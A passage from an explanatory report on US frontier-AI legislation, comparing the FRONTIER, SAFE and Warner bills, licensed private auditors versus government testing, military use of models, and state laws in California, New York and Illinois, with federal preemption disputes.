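Hashim and colleagues describe the bills as regulating how companies develop and release models, not how the armed forces use them. The July version of FRONTIER also excluded "lawful federal activity" from its definition of catastrophic risk. A model could therefore pass every check and then be used in a targeting system with no new rule on human review. Schiff's June bill on lethal operations addresses that issue more directly.

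SAFE would grant the broadest powers of the three and was the only one with a Republican sponsor. It would make developers liable for harm from their models' unintended actions against outsiders, and would let CAISI require limits on how fast capabilities grow. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Maloy says SAFE gives companies clear rules while leaving room for state safeguards. The emergency powers would start almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months to start.

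Warner's bill comes closer to a security standard. It would require companies to give the NSA access to a model, including its weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), at least 21 days before release. A company that broke this rule would have seven days to withdraw the model and provide access before facing a fine of at least $100,000 a day. The NSA's security guidance would remain voluntary.

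Companies also write their own proposals. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) argued that a draft Anthropic had circulated to lawmakers was much weaker than FRONTIER and might make it legally harder to block a dangerous release than it already was. Anthropic refused some military uses of Claude while proposing a law that critics thought too lenient on developers, so a company's position on military use is a poor guide to its position on regulation.

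### Private auditors and state laws

The July FRONTIER Act would have created a market in licensed auditors. Developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire one to assess them continuously. The auditor could inspect unredacted records at any time and would have 72 hours to notify the commerce secretary of an imminent catastrophic risk. Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day.

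Andrew Freedman, whose organisation Fathom promotes this model, argues in a statement published by Capitol Releases that fixed rules cannot keep up with AI but competing auditors can. The armed contractors' audits, which companies also paid for, are a reason for caution. FRONTIER would have had the Government Accountability Office report every year on the auditors' independence. Those reports could reveal a lack of independence, but companies would still pay their auditors.

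The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that government assessments might be faster and more independent while there are only about five leading developers. For military systems, a government testing office can also protect classified data without security clearances for a new industry of private auditors. NetChoice, a technology trade group, said in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* that audits and data-sharing could expose trade secrets. According to Hashim and colleagues, the White House's SI Force has told leading developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December.

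States have moved faster than Congress. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares laws in California, New York and Illinois that cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. Illinois was the first to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that in November California proposed emergency shutdowns and independent monitors in AI laboratories.

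The dispute over whether federal law should replace these state rules has shifted in the states' favour. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called an earlier federal draft the best safety framework yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good because it overrode so many state laws. FRONTIER's July version would still have blocked new state requirements for audits and incident reports, but its November revision set a federal minimum instead.

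State laws cannot control how the US armed forces fight, because the Constitution makes federal law supreme, but they can control state and local police. Even the July version of FRONTIER would have let states keep their own rules for buying and using AI.
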